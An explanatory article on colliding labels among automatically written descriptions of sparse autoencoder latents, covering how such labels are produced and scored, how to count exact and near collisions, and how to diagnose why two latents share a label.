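# Colliding labels in automated descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents: counting them, testing them and writing better ones

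## How latents get their labels, and what it means for labels to collide

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model to break each activation into a few parts, called latents, drawn from a large learned set. An SAE can have thousands to millions of latents, too many for people to study by hand, so a second language model usually writes a short description of each one, called its label. A label collision occurs when two or more latents have the same label, or labels so similar that a reader could not tell them apart. McCann (2026) named the problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, though researchers had noticed parts of it earlier.

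### What a latent is

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. An SAE takes one such vector, $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ entries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the encoder as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

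and the decoder as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero. In Gemma Scope, it zeroes every entry below a threshold, which training adjusts separately for each latent. A latent "fires" on a token when its entry $f_i$ is above zero. The latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$. The latent adds this vector, multiplied by $f_i$, to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the number of latents that fire.

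Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues avoid the word because it also refers to the concepts that researchers suppose the language model itself represents, and a latent may not match any of those concepts.

### How a latent gets its label

Latents come out of this training without labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that collects texts, writes labels and then scores the labels. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each latent fired. They then showed an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They instructed it to describe briefly what the excerpts have in common and not to list alternative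 readings. They put the cost of labeling a million latents this way at $200.

The explainer receives excerpts for one latent at a time and no information about any other. Later methods mostly work the same way. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still describes summarizing a latent's most strongly activating texts as a prominent approach, and lists "insufficiently discriminative" labels among that approach's known faults.

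The last step is to score the label. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that should separate texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not. A judge, also a language model, uses the label to sort the texts.

- **Detection.** The judge reads the label and a shuffled batch of whole excerpts, and marks those on which it expects the latent to fire. The detection score is the share of excerpts it sorts correctly.
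- **Fuzzing.** Each excerpt comes with certain tokens highlighted, and the judge decides from the label whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires. The fuzzing score is the share of excerpts on which that decision is right.

Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 and a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a dictionary (an SAE and its set of latents) of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. A randomly assigned label scores 0.51 on both. The two scores can differ sharply for the same label. One of their labels, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognize a suitable "is" when it was highlighted, but the label was too vague about context for the judge to pick out the right sentences.

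### Four latents about derivatives

While looking for groups of latents that work together, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) printed many labels side by side. It used a Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE has 16,384 latents, of which about 68 on average are active on a token. One group of 26 latents includes latent 3510, "Mathematical expressions related to derivatives", and latent 3954, "Mathematical concepts related to derivatives and calculus".

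GPT-4o-mini wrote both labels, which come from Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing and searching latents. Neuronpedia lists both latents in the same dictionary, which has at least two more latents with labels of the same kind. In the table, "promoted" tokens are those that get the largest increase in next-token likelihood from the decoder direction.

| Latent | Label by GPT-4o-mini | Share of tokens on which it fires | Some promoted tokens |
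|---|---|---|---|
| 3510 | mathematical expressions related to derivatives | 0.556% | InitVars, endphp, IsMutable |
| 3954 | mathematical concepts related to derivatives and calculus | 1.526% | WriteBarrier, GOTREF, Chappell |
| 7537 | mathematical expressions and notations related to derivatives | 0.726% | slope, gradients, derivative |
| 6290 | mathematical and scientific terms related to derivatives and parameters in equations | 0.756% | factors, parameter, variables |

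These are not four copies of one latent. Latent 3954 fires nearly three times as often as latent 3510. If the two percentages come from the same texts, as the identical settings on Neuronpedia suggest, then latent 3510 does not fire on at least 63 percent of the tokens where latent 3954 does. Their lists of the ten most promoted tokens also have no token in common. Most of those tokens are fragments of code or of languages other than English, with no visible tie to calculus. This does not refute the labels, because the explainer was describing the texts on which a latent fires, and these can differ from what the latent promotes in the output.

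A different explainer helped with some of the four latents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label for latent 7537 mentions f'(x) notation, and its label for latent 6290 mentions derivatives with respect to variables, which at least gives a reader something to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku relabeled the original pair, but the new labels are as close as the old ones. Its label for latent 3510 describes expressions involving derivatives, with a focus on "differentiation and calculus notation", and its label for latent 3954 describes calculus-related expressions, "particularly involving derivatives and mathematical notation".

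Levinson's other groups contain similar cases. One has six latents with labels about quoted speech and dialogue, including "Direct quotations and dialogue in the text" and "Quoted speech and dialogue within the text". Another has at least five latents with labels about dates. Levinson grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, so look-alike labels are probably more common within these groups than in the dictionary as a whole. The examples show that such labels exist in a widely used set, but not how common they are.

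### Describing a latent and identifying it

People use labels both to describe latents and to identify them, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. A label is true of a latent, and so describes it, if the latent fires on the kind of text the label names. A label identifies a latent if it is true of that latent but not of its neighbors, the latents most like it in decoder direction, firing pattern or label text. As McCann argues, a label must be true of a latent to identify it, but that is not enough. The label "mathematical expressions related to derivatives" may satisfy someone who wants to know roughly what latent 3510 responds to, but someone who has only that phrase to find latent 3510 among the four in the table will have to guess.

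Within one dictionary, a sufficiently accurate label is nearly enough to identify a latent. If a label picked out exactly the texts on which a latent fires, with no misses or false alarms, any other latent it described equally well would have to fire on the same texts. Latents 3510 and 3954 do not fire on exactly the same texts, so no single label can be exact for both. In practice, though, labels are far from exact, and the usual scores penalize one kind of error especially lightly.

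A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every use of the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't". To extend that example, suppose the same dictionary has another latent that fires on "stop" in phrases like "bus stop". The broad label would describe both latents tolerably well, but it wouldn't distinguish them.

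A detection test may well miss the fault. The texts on which the latent is inactive are normally random excerpts, which seldom contain the word "stop", so the judge rarely sees a case in which the broad label misleads it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not separate a latent from others highly similar to it. A high detection score is therefore decent evidence that a label describes its latent, but weak evidence that it distinguishes it from similar latents. McCann proposed a discrimination score to close this gap, testing a label on its latent's texts and those of a chosen neighbor.

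### Collision and polysemanticity

Collision is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, a better-known difficulty in which one neuron or latent responds to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that appears polysemantic. It activates most strongly on texts about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and an explainer given only those texts wrote a label about buffers. An explainer given texts from the whole range of activation strengths added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (from the television show). The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

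In polysemanticity, one latent has many meanings, and the remedy was to show the explainer more of that latent's own texts. In a collision, many latents share one meaning, at least according to their labels. More texts from the same latent may not help then, because the label lacks a contrast with other latents. McCann calls collision the dual of polysemanticity and notes that a latent with a single, clear meaning can still collide with others. The two problems can also occur together, since a vague label that covers several meanings of one latent will often be true of many other latents.

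### Exact collisions, near collisions and the set

McCann's definition is short. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of latents and let $E(f)$ be the label of latent $f$. The collision cluster of $f$ is

$$C_E(f) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : E(g) = E(f) \,\},$$

that is, every latent in the set with the same label, $f$ included. An exact collision occurs when this cluster has more than one member. A computer can check that by comparing strings, once somebody has settled small matters such as capital letters. (Levinson prints the derivatives labels with an initial capital and Neuronpedia prints them without.)

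By this definition the four derivatives latents do not collide, since no two of their labels match word for word. They are near collisions, because the labels differ but a reader who knew only the labels could not say which latent was which. Identifying near collisions requires a judgment of similarity from a person, a language model or a numerical measure with a cutoff, so the count depends on who judges or where the cutoff lies. Near collisions also do not always form separate groups. A reader might be unable to distinguish the label of latent 3510 from that of latent 6290, which includes "parameters in equations", or the label of latent 6290 from another in Levinson's group, "Components and notations related to mathematical and physical formulas", but could probably distinguish the first label from the third.

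Both definitions depend on the set $\mathcal{F}$. Adding latents to $\mathcal{F}$ can enlarge a collision cluster but never shrink it, so a claim that a label collides means little unless we know which latents were compared.

The narrowest useful set is one dictionary at one layer, as in the derivatives example. If labels collide there, the SAE keeps the latents separate when it decomposes the same activation, so a reader has good reason to ask how they differ. Even "one layer" can be ambiguous. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of seven sizes, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and a derivatives latent in one dictionary may be much the same as a derivatives latent in the next.

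A set that spans several layers will also contain collisions between latents at different layers. These latents are distinct by construction, since each belongs to its own layer's dictionary, but they may respond to the same thing because the model carries information from layer to layer. McCann, whose own data mix layers and models, allows that some of this repetition may reflect the model rather than a fault in the labels. Collisions can also occur across models. Neuronpedia labels one latent in a dictionary for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B "functions and mathematical expressions related to derivatives". That latent would join the near collisions above if the set included both models, although nobody would expect a label to identify the model its latent came from.

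### Who is affected

Colliding labels affect anyone who uses a label to find a latent. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors by how similar their labels are to a query. A query about derivatives could return any of the latents in the table, and their labels give little reason to choose one over another. The choice matters more for people who steer, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its output. Latent 7537 promotes words such as "slope" and "gradients" and latent 3510 does not, so steering with them may well have different effects even though their labels are nearly the same.

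Circuit diagrams trace how some latents influence others on the way to an output, and they usually show latents as labeled nodes. McCann advises reading a claim that the model uses a "plural nouns" latent for some task as a claim that it uses one of the latents with that label.

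## How to count collisions, and how common they are

Few counts of label collisions have been published. The most detailed covers 722 latents that people labeled by hand. As of October 2026, there appears to be no count of duplicate labels in Neuronpedia's exports, Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, a similar release of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

### Counting exact collisions

For someone who searches or steers with one dictionary, the relevant collisions are those among all its labeled latents. Counting only within a random sample gives too low a count, because the sample often leaves out other latents with the same label. If exactly two latents in a dictionary of 32,768 share a label, a random sample of 2,000 that includes one has about a 6 percent chance of including the other, so the label will usually look unique. Sampling avoids this problem only if one compares each sampled latent with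 the whole dictionary.

The count also needs one label per latent, preferably from a single explainer. Neuronpedia stores two labels for latent 7094 of a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "instances of duplication or duplicate-related terms", and GPT-4o-mini wrote "terms related to duplication and redundancy". In a set that mixed the two explainers, the count could miss a collision between two latents only because the explainers phrased the same idea differently. The count must also exclude latents without a label, since a program would otherwise treat all the blanks as one large cluster.

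The next step is to normalize the strings by removing differences that carry no meaning. Lowercasing and trimming spaces and final periods is mostly harmless, although lowercasing would merge the label "US" for the country with "us" for the pronoun. Cutting stock openings such as "instances of" or "references to" turns some near collisions into exact ones, so anyone who does this should report the count both before and after.

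A program can then group the identical strings. Let $N$ be the number of latents, $k$ the number of different labels, and $n_a$ the number of latents with label $a$, which is the size of that label's collision cluster.

The simplest measure is the share of latents in clusters of two or more. It answers the question of how often a latent has a label to itself, but a label on two latents counts the same as a label on a hundred. Cluster size fills that gap, and so does a measure from information theory that McCann calls descriptive resolution. Pick a latent $F$ at random from the set and let $A$ be its label. The mutual information between them is

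$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

The first term is the number of bits, or perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, needed to pick one latent out of $N$. Once a reader knows the label $a$, $n_a$ candidates remain, and choosing among them takes another $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The sum averages these remaining bits over all latents. The labels supply all $\log_2 N$ bits if every label is unique, and none if every latent has the same label.

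Identifying one latent out of four takes 2 bits. If two of the four have the label "dates", one "derivatives" and one "quoted speech", someone who reads "dates" still has to choose between two latents, which takes 1 more bit. Half of the latents have that label, so the labels leave 0.5 bits unresolved on average and supply the other 1.5.

### The 722 human labels

McCann applied these measures to labels that Marks and colleagues wrote by hand and released with *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The labels describe latents from SAEs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M.

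| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Latents | 722 |
| Different labels | 235 |
| Latents that share their label with another | 593 (82.1%) |
| Latents in clusters of ten or more | 291 (40.3%) |
| Largest cluster | 101 latents, "plural nouns" |
| Bits needed to identify a latent | 9.50 |
| Bits the labels supply | 6.65 (70.0%) |
| Bits left over | 2.85 |

Of the 2.85 leftover bits, 1.62 are due to having too few labels, since 235 labels can supply at most $\log_2 235$, or 7.88 bits, even when used equally often. The other 1.23 are due to the annotators using some labels far more than others. The label "plural nouns" alone adds $(101/722)\log_2 101$, or 0.93 bits, about a third of the leftover.

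McCann also reports a mean cluster size of 3.07 and a median of 1. Both look small beside a collision rate of 82 percent because they are calculated over labels, not latents. The mean is 722 latents divided by 235 labels. A label that occurs once counts as much as a common one such as "plural nouns", and 129 of the 235 labels occur only once. The paper's table writes this quantity as the mean of $|C_E(f)|$, the size of the cluster that contains latent $f$, which would more naturally mean an average over latents. That average would be the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen latent.

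Averaging cluster size over latents counts each cluster once for every latent in it, which gives $\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$. McCann lists the fifteen largest clusters, with 101, 36, 25, 19, 19, 18, 18, 18, 14, 13, 10, 9, 9, 9 and 8 latents. They hold 326 latents, and the squares of their sizes add up to 14,588. The 129 unique labels add 129. The remaining 267 latents share 91 labels, each with between two and eight latents. The squares of these cluster sizes add up to at least 789, if the sizes are as even as possible, and at most 1,209, if they are as uneven as possible. The total is between 15,506 and 15,926, and dividing by the 722 latents gives an average of 21.5 to 22.1.

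So on average, a randomly chosen latent has the same label as about 21 others. The very large "plural nouns" cluster pulls this figure up, and the median latent is in a smaller cluster. McCann reports that the twenty most common labels cover 50.1 percent of latents, which places the median latent in the twentieth cluster. The sizes above imply that this cluster has between four and seven members.

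Suppose someone tries to find a latent from its label alone, guessing at random among the $n_a$ latents that carry it. The guess is right with probability $1/n_a$, so trying this once for each of the $n_a$ latents gives one expected success, however large $n_a$ is. The corpus has 235 labels for 722 latents, so the expected success rate is 235/722, or 33 percent. The 129 latents with unique labels account for more than half of the expected successes. The rate is only 18 percent for the 593 latents that share a label, and about 1 percent for a "plural nouns" latent.

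McCann's 3.07 is the inverse of this success rate, so it is useful, but it isn't the size of a typical latent's cluster. McCann also converts the 2.85 leftover bits into an "effective alphabet" of about 7.2 latents, meaning that the remaining uncertainty is the same as choosing among 7.2 equally likely candidates. Maintainers will probably find the success rate and the average over latents easiest to use, since the first describes what happens to someone who starts from a label and the second describes what happens to a given latent.

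### How far the human labels generalize

These figures describe one corpus, which is not a random sample of latents. Marks and colleagues were tracing circuits, and their labels lean heavily toward grammar. The fifteen most common labels, which include "plural animate nouns", "promotes singular verbs" and "she", all concern grammatical number or gender and cover 45 percent of the latents. Many latents in such a narrow set will fit the same few terms. A random draw from a dictionary would also include latents for dates, code, legal language and other subjects, and its labels might collide much less.

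The labels supply 80.9 percent of the possible bits for Pythia 70M but only 61.8 percent for Gemma 2 2B. McCann attributes the gap largely to the number of Gemma latents from the same conceptual region. If that is right, the collision rate depends a good deal on which latents the annotators chose.

The corpus also mixes layers. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Someone who works with a single dictionary needs to know how often labels collide inside it, and McCann doesn't report that.

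The list of the largest clusters gives a rough lower limit on how many latents share both a label and a site with another latent. A site is a layer together with a component, such as the residual stream or the attention output, and the list gives the number of sites at which each label occurs. "Plural nouns" covers 101 latents at 18 sites. At most 17 of those latents can be the only one at their site, so at least 84 share a site with another "plural nouns" latent. The same reasoning across all fifteen labels gives a total of at least 239. This limit assumes that sites in the two models are counted separately. It also assumes that the table's definition of a site is correct, although the paper elsewhere calls the same 18 "distinct layers". Some collisions can be read directly from the list. Ten latents are labelled "she" and nine are labelled "he", and each label occurs at only one site.

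The reported corpus sizes also do not match. McCann describes 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate entry, which should leave 746. The analysis covers 722, and McCann does not account for the other 24. These are too few to change the overall result. The share of latents in collisions would be 79.5 percent if all 24 had unique labels, and 85.9 percent if each matched a different label that now looks unique.

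A bigger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to machine-written labels. McCann argues that the collision rate for human labels is a lower bound, because the annotators were experts with all the activation data and no time limit, whereas an explainer sees fewer texts and uses a narrower range of phrases. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, since McCann says nobody measured the rate for machine labels in this work.

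Machine labels may well have fewer exact collisions than these human labels, but a great many near collisions, as with the derivatives latents. The human labels are very short, averaging 2.98 words, and 73 percent have three words or fewer. GPT-4o-mini's labels for the four derivatives latents have between five and eleven words, and longer labels can differ in more ways. The annotators also left some distinctions out of the labels. They wrote separate notes for 70 latents, and notes on "plural nouns" latents include "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". An explainer that writes a whole phrase might include such a detail in the label.

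### Counting near collisions

Even among the human labels, exact matching misses some likely collisions. The corpus has 18 latents labeled "promotes plural verbs", 14 labeled "predicts plural verbs" and 9 labeled "promotes plural verb forms". If these labels mean the same thing, the 41 latents form one cluster, but exact matching splits them into three.

The usual way to find near collisions is to compare text embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. After every label is embedded, the similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Pairs with a similarity above some cutoff are candidates.

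There is no standard similarity cutoff. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, embedded GPT-4o-mini's labels for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They grouped the labels in each layer at cutoffs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to see whether their results depended on the choice. They cite one earlier source that proposed 0.5 for separating distinct groups, and another that found unrelated concepts typically score between 0.05 and 0.30 with the embedding model they used, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Low cutoffs suited their aim of finding latents with unrelated meanings. Counting near collisions requires a much higher cutoff, because labels on related subjects can still be easy to tell apart.

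A cutoff also does not carry over from one embedding model to another. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a different embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on Neuronpedia's default labels for a Llama dictionary. Even for pairs of latents with very different decoder directions, the average similarity between labels was 0.475, above all four cutoffs that Gong and colleagues tried. With that embedding model, a cutoff of 0.40 would probably put most of the dictionary into one group.

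The cutoff therefore needs to be checked by hand. One can sort the pairs into bands by similarity, read perhaps fifty pairs from each of the upper bands, and record how often a reader cannot tell which label belongs to which latent. A random sample of all pairs would contain almost no difficult cases, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs of labels and nearly all of them are plainly different.

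Latents with labels from two explainers offer another benchmark for similarity, though none of these papers uses it. The two labels show how much wording can vary when the latent stays the same. If the labels of two different latents are as similar as that, a reader has little chance of telling the latents apart. Neuronpedia has an example in a second dictionary for GPT-2 Small, trained at a later layer. GPT-3.5 Turbo labels latent 5918 "instances of the word 'duplicate' or related terms" and latent 7094 "instances of duplication or duplicate-related terms". These labels are closer in wording than the labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini give to latent 7094. Part of the resemblance comes from the opening "instances of", which GPT-3.5 Turbo often uses, and this is a reason to remove stock openings before comparing labels.

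The labels "singular subjects" and "plural subjects" are likely to get similar embeddings because they share a word and a topic, but no reader would confuse them. A language model judge can partly correct for this if it is given both labels and asked whether they could describe the same latent. Judging all 134 million pairs would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to select candidate pairs with embeddings and run the judge only on those. The judge's decisions also need to be checked by hand.

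It is safer to report the number of latents with at least one near-collision partner than the number of clusters. A clustering program may join a chain of near collisions into one group even if the labels at the two ends of the chain are easy to tell apart, and the group's size depends on the program's settings.

These counts still measure only the labels, and two labels can look different without helping anyone tell the latents apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five latents from one SAE that all broadly refer to coffee but have different descriptions. The latents were tested on categories of words, each chosen to fit one of the descriptions. All five generally responded to every category, and none responded significantly more to the words that matched its own description. A count based on wording could treat these as five separate labels, although the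 differences between them did not predict where the latents fired.

### Machine-written labels on distant latents

In the same paper, He and colleagues use the closest measure to a collision rate for machine-written labels, which they call the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate. They took 2,000 of the 32,768 latents in a Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity both between the two decoder directions and between the two label embeddings.

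They then took the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest decoder similarity and called these pairs vector-distant. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of these pairs, $s_{ij}^{\text{text}}$ the similarity between the labels of latents $i$ and $j$, and $q_{90}^{\text{text}}$ the value that only the top 10 percent of all pairs reach on label similarity. The rate is

$$\text{FSSR} = \frac{\left|\{(i,j)\in\mathcal{D} : s_{ij}^{\text{text}} \ge q_{90}^{\text{text}}\}\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\times 100\% .$$

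It is the share of vector-distant pairs whose label similarity is in the top tenth of all pairs. A sample of 2,000 latents has 1,999,000 pairs, so $\mathcal{D}$ contains about 199,900.

| Labels | Feature Semantic Similarity Rate | Average label similarity of vector-distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |

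He and colleagues report a lower rate still for labels from an explainer that they trained themselves.

If label similarity were unrelated to the similarity of the decoder directions, 10 percent of the vector-distant pairs would fall in the top tenth for label similarity by chance. Labels that reflect the directions even slightly should score below 10 percent, and the Claude labels do. The default labels score well above it, so distant latents had very similar labels more often than pairs in general.

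He and colleagues attribute this to broad descriptions. For example, Neuronpedia labels one vector-distant pair "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Their own explainer's label for one of these latents mentions HTML and CSS elements, and its label for the other mentions database migration code. Vague labels surely explain part of the result, but they cannot explain all of it. If an explainer spread vague labels evenly over the dictionary, the rate would move toward 10 percent but not past it. For the rate to reach 15.92 percent, similar labels must be more common on latents whose directions lie far apart, and He and colleagues don't explore why.

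The rate barely measures collisions between neighbors. Levinson found the derivatives latents by grouping similar decoder directions, so pairs like those would hardly ever be vector-distant. If an explainer gave two neighbors the same label, the pair would not count against it, and could even improve its score slightly by taking a place in the top tenth that a vector-distant pair might otherwise fill. He and colleagues regard some similarity between neighbors' labels as desirable. In their example, their explainer's labels for the latents for the verbs "has" and "have" both mention possession or existence.

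The rate of 15.92 percent is a share of pairs, not of labels. A pair counts when its labels are in the top tenth for similarity, but such labels can still be easy to tell apart. Most readers could distinguish the web development label from the database label, for example. The threshold is also relative, so if all the labels in a set became more alike by the same amount, the threshold would rise with them and the rate would stay the same. The average similarity in the last column of the table does not have this problem, and it also favors the Claude labels, though by less.

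The comparison is good evidence that the explainer matters, because both rows cover the same latents and the rate for the default labels was more than twice the rate for Claude's. The evidence comes from only one layer of one model, and the paper gives no margin of error for either rate.

### Labels from a fixed vocabulary

Some methods choose each label from a list of words instead of having a language model write it. This makes exact collisions much more likely, because the list limits how many different labels there can be. A label chosen from 20,000 words can carry at most 14.3 bits of information, but distinguishing a million latents takes about 20 bits, so each word used would label at least 50 latents on average.

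*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) reports a count for neurons in an ordinary network rather than for SAE latents. It labeled the 512 units in a layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. With single concepts as labels, each concept applied to 2.61 units on average, and 42 percent of the concepts applied to only one unit. If every unit had a label, there were about 196 concepts, about 82 of them used only once, so about 84 percent of the units shared a label. This is close to McCann's 82 percent, even though the two sets are very different. In both cases, a small number of short labels had to cover a larger number of units.

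In the same study, labels could also combine several concepts into a logical formula. With up to three concepts per formula, 97 percent of the labels were unique, and with up to ten, all were. For a second model, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of unique labels rose from 39 percent with single concepts to 86 percent with three. Longer labels can therefore remove nearly all exact collisions, but the extra terms may not help a reader identify a unit, because two formulas can differ only in a term that hardly affects where the unit fires.

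Papers on SAEs for vision models show collisions but don't count them. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They named each latent with whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words had the CLIP embedding closest to the latent's decoder direction. Two latents that responded to different kinds of bridge both got the name "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the more specific name. When they removed "bridges", the latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", apparently after cities with well-known bridges of each kind. In one test they merged all latents with the same name, which presupposes collisions, but they don't say how many there were.

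A fixed vocabulary can also hide collisions. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took its vocabulary from common words in image captions, which include "blue", "blau" and "bleu" as well as "bird" and "birdie". Two latents for the color blue could get different names from that list, so comparing strings would miss the collision. The study reports that only 140 names pass a series of quality checks for one SAE with 6,144 latents, but not how many latents shared a name before those checks.

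### A count for a public dictionary

A proper count of collisions among machine-written labels is technically feasible, because Neuronpedia offers its data as exports and a single dictionary is small enough for an ordinary computer. The Gemma Scope dictionary that contains the four derivatives latents would be a good place to start because it is small and widely used.

1. Take the labels that one explainer wrote for the whole dictionary and drop the latents that have none.
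2. Normalize the strings and count how many latents carry each label. Report $N$, $k$, the share of latents in clusters of two or more, the average cluster size over latents, the success rate $k/N$ and the leftover bits, along with the twenty most common labels.
3. Embed the labels and record, for each latent, which other latent has the most similar label.
4. Read a sample of these pairs from each band of similarity, and estimate what share of latents have a partner that a reader could not tell apart from them.
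5. Repeat the count with a second explainer's labels for the same latents.

Such a count would give a maintainer the collision rate for that dictionary, but it would not settle McCann's conjecture that machine labels collide more than human ones. A whole dictionary differs from the human corpus of 722 latents both in which latents it contains and in having many more of them, and both differences affect the rate. A fair test would be to have an explainer label the same 722 latents and run the same count on both sets of labels.

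## Finding out why two latents share a label

The right fix for two latents with matching labels depends on why the labels match. If the latents are nearly identical, no new wording will separate them, and the label set only needs a note that links them. If they fire in different contexts, each label should include its latent's context. Four measurements are usually enough to tell such cases apart.

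### Four measurements for each pair

The decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions. It is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold for a high cosine depends on the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) matched latents between dictionaries of different sizes with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but only 0.4 for Gemma Scope. They chose both cutoffs by exploring the data.

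For firing overlap, let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of tokens on which the two latents fire in a large sample of text. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity,

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the share of tokens with at least one of the latents active on which both are active. This number can hide a simple relationship. If a narrow latent fires on 100 tokens, all of them among the 1,000 on which a broad latent fires, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.10. It therefore helps to compute containment as well, which is the share of the rarer latent's tokens on which the other latent also fires. Here it is 100 percent.

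Firing rates alone can rule out a near-duplicate. For example, derivatives latent 3954 fires nearly three times as often as derivatives latent 3510, so their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.36. Very weak activations can distort the overlap. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied groups of latents that fire together, counted a latent in GPT-2 Small as active only when its activation was above 1.5.

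Next, someone reads texts on which only one of the two latents fires, perhaps twenty for each latent, and tries to state a rule that separates the two groups. They can then test the rule on a few more texts that they held back. This step takes the most time, but a rule that works also provides the wording needed to tell the two labels apart.

The last step is to compare the tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes. These tokens show part of the latent's output role (its effect on the model's predictions), while the texts show its input role (what makes it fire).

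No single similarity score can replace these measurements. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or unrelated directions and always fire together, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. In trained SAEs, decoder similarity and activation similarity are often correlated. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, decoder cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

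The link seems weaker within one dictionary. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that, on average, 21.5 percent of latent pairs with closely aligned decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3 percent, one latent's firing positions were largely a subset of the other's. Training may explain the difference, because it discourages two latents in the same dictionary from firing on a token where one would do, but puts no such pressure on latents in separate dictionaries.

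The table gives the likely cause for each pattern at a single layer. Real pairs will often fall between rows.

| Decoder cosine | Firing overlap | Texts on which only one fires | Promoted tokens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | No readable difference | Much the same | Near-duplicate latents |
| High | Low | Different contexts of one concept | Much the same | Feature splitting |
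| Varies | Low Jaccard similarity, high containment | Nearly all from the broad latent | Varies | A broad and a narrow latent |
| Varies | Near zero | The narrow latent fires in a gap left by the broad one | Varies | Absorption |
| Low | High | Few | Different | Same inputs, different effects |
| Low | Low | Different subjects | Different | A vague label |

### Labels that fit neither latent

A vague label is the easiest cause to check, because detection scores often exist already. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M and labeled the latents automatically. In one of these SAEs, latent 6649 has the label "Punctuation marks", and the label of latent 3361 begins "Punctuation marks or short words connecting or separating clauses". Their detection scores are 0.49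 and 0.46, and a judge that guessed would score about 0.50, because the test used equal numbers of active and inactive texts. The labels collide, but neither is a reliable description of its latent. Paulo and Belrose picked these two latents as examples of low scores, so they do not show how common the problem is.

A label can also score well but be vague because of the texts the explainer was given. If these came only from the strongest activations, and the two latents differ mainly in their weaker ones, the examples didn't show the difference. One way to check a pair is to compare the two latents' texts at the top of their activation ranges and again in the middle. If the texts differ only in the middle, new labels based on the whole range may be enough to distinguish the latents.

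### Near-duplicate latents

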